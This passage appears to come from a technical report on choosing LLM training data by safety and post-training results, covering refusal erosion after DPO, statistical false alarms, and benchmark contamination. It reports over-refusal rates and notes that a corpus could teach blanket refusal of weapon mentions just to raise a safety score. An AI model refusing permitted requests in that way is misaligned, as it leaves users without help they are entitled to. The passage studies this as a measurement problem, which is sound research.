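Among the open recipes of 2025 and 2026 covered here, Olmo 3's comes closest to this design. Ettinger and colleagues chose its pretraining mixture by the bits-per-byte scores of small base models, but they tested mid-training data more fully. They first continued training a model on 5 billion tokens from a new source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared it with a second model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. They then put promising sources into a complete 100-billion-token mixture and tested the resulting model before and after a quick round of SFT.

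They went through five rounds of complete mixtures and published results for three:

| Round | Base-model average | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7 | 35.2 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 35.3 |
| 5 | 53.1 | 37.3 |

Between rounds 1 and 3, the base average rose by a full point, while the average after SFT hardly changed. The two averages use different tests, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the average after SFT gave the developers a reason to keep looking. However, a single average could hide a change in refusals.

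The SmolLM3 team instead ran its main data ablations on the full 3-billion-parameter model, with 50 billion or 100 billion tokens per run, because a much smaller model might struggle with many languages that a larger one could absorb. It judged these runs by base-model benchmarks. When HELMET scores for base models varied too much between seeds, the team switched to RULER, although Gao and colleagues had recommended reducing the noise with SFT.

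SmolLM3's main post-training tests covered mathematics, code, science, instruction following, tool use, several languages and long context, but not safety. Many of these tests weren't ready when post-training began, and the post-training team got RULER only days before release. Hugging Face now calls the delay a mistake and advises choosing the tests well before the base model is finished. Without them, a pretraining team can't use results from post-trained models to choose its data.

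Soofi S's developers also ranked their mixtures by base-model scores. None of the three teams describes choosing its main pretraining mixture by safety results or by performance after post-training. Anthropic's experiment on removing weapons-related text did compare filters by a safety outcome, how much hazardous knowledge the model kept, but the published results don't cover later fine-tuning. Companies that publish less may run fuller tests privately.

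Hugging Face also advises that a change that hurts at small scale can confidently be ruled out at large scale, but this rule is risky for data. Unfiltered Common Crawl did worst in small models and best in large ones, and 4chan text made the base model worse but the post-trained model better. A poor early result should lower a corpus's priority, but it should still get one larger or longer test if there is a specific reason to expect a reversal.

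### Would the ranking depend on the post-training recipe?

The results of an ablation that includes post-training depend to some extent on the post-training recipe. An SFT dataset called WebInstruct seemed excellent, but a Hugging Face model trained on it answered greetings such as "How are you?" with equations. Ranking corpora with that recipe would reveal little about how they would perform in a good assistant. How well safety text protected against refusal erosion also depended on the preference data used for DPO.

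The direction of an effect can be more stable than its size. Lu and colleagues saw less erosion in both models when they lowered the DPO learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the safety-text model still lost less than the other. Developers can therefore test each corpus with two recipes and act only when the same corpus does better under both. If the better corpus depends on the recipe, the result from the recipe closer to the planned one should count for more, and changing the recipe may be easier than changing the corpus.

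Someone should also read the model's answers. SmolLM3's developers discovered by chatting with it that a bug had removed every system message from the SFT data, so the model ignored instructions to play a character. Fixing the bug did not change the benchmark scores.

### Are 1-billion-parameter models too weak for safety tests?

Small models are too weak for some tests. After SFT, the safety-text model that Lu and colleagues trained scored 24.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. After DPO, it followed all the instructions in only 17% of prompts on IFEval, a test of instruction following. But a model doesn't need much knowledge to learn to refuse. This one refused most harmful requests after SFT, and its later loss of refusals was easy to measure.

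A small model can't show whether a more capable one would give useful help with something dangerous. That may be why the web-text and safety-text models differed so little in measured harm. Hugging Face reports that models of 3 billion parameters can work well as assistants but that performance usually drops steeply below 1 billion. Tests of dangerous knowledge, tool use or long plans therefore belong in the larger runs. A difference in refusals at 1 billion parameters is worth following up, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a corpus is safe.

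### More outcomes mean more false alarms

Measuring nine outcomes at four checkpoints gives 36 comparisons between two corpora. If the corpora were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% significance level would be

1 − 0.95³⁶ = 84%.

Many of the outcomes would rise and fall together, so the true figure is probably lower, but still too high to ignore.

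The simplest remedy is to name one or two main outcomes before training and treat the rest as leads to check. A stricter one is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0014 for 36 comparisons. The difference in refusals that Lu and colleagues found after DPO had a p-value of 0.002, which would pass with 20 comparisons (a limit of 0.0025) but not with 36. Strict limits can therefore miss real effects when each corpus has only three seeds.

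Grouping related tests also reduces the number of comparisons. Ettinger and colleagues used 23,000 scores from 70 models to find benchmarks that ranked models in similar ways, then averaged the scores within each group. They dropped some yes-or-no benchmarks because models tended to swing between favouring "yes" and favouring "no". Safety tests need the same grouping and screening, and enough prompts to limit sampling noise. On 500 prompts, two models with the same true refusal rate of 60% would typically differ by about 3 percentage points through sampling alone.

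When an ablation compares many corpora, the one with the highest score also tends to look better than it is. Suppose twelve corpora are equally good and random variation in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3.3 points too high on average. Repeating the comparison with new seeds can show whether the top corpus is really better.

### Could choosing data by a safety score spoil the score?

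When developers select corpora by safety score, they may choose ones that improve the score without making the model safer. For example, a corpus could teach a model to refuse anything that mentions a weapon, or it could include the test prompts. Lu and colleagues found that 196 of the 1,000 prompts they took from one refusal benchmark also appeared in the sources of their safety text, and removed these prompts from their main results.

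Measuring over-refusal alongside refusal guards against the first problem, although the effect of safety text on over-refusal can differ between model families. Safety text increased over-refusal in OLMo 2 but not in Pythia, where the rates after DPO were 37.7% with safety text and 37.8% with web text.

A hidden test set helps with both problems. Ettinger and colleagues reserved four benchmarks and didn't run Olmo 3 on them until its release. None of the four measures safety, but developers could do the same with a set of harmful and harmless requests that the data team never sees.

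Using safety results as a limit is also safer than using them as a target. A developer could reject any corpus that raises refusal erosion or over-refusal above a preset level, then choose among the rest by ability. The developer would then have much less reason to search for text that happens to suit the safety test, and the limit would still have ruled out a corpus whose problems appeared only after DPO.
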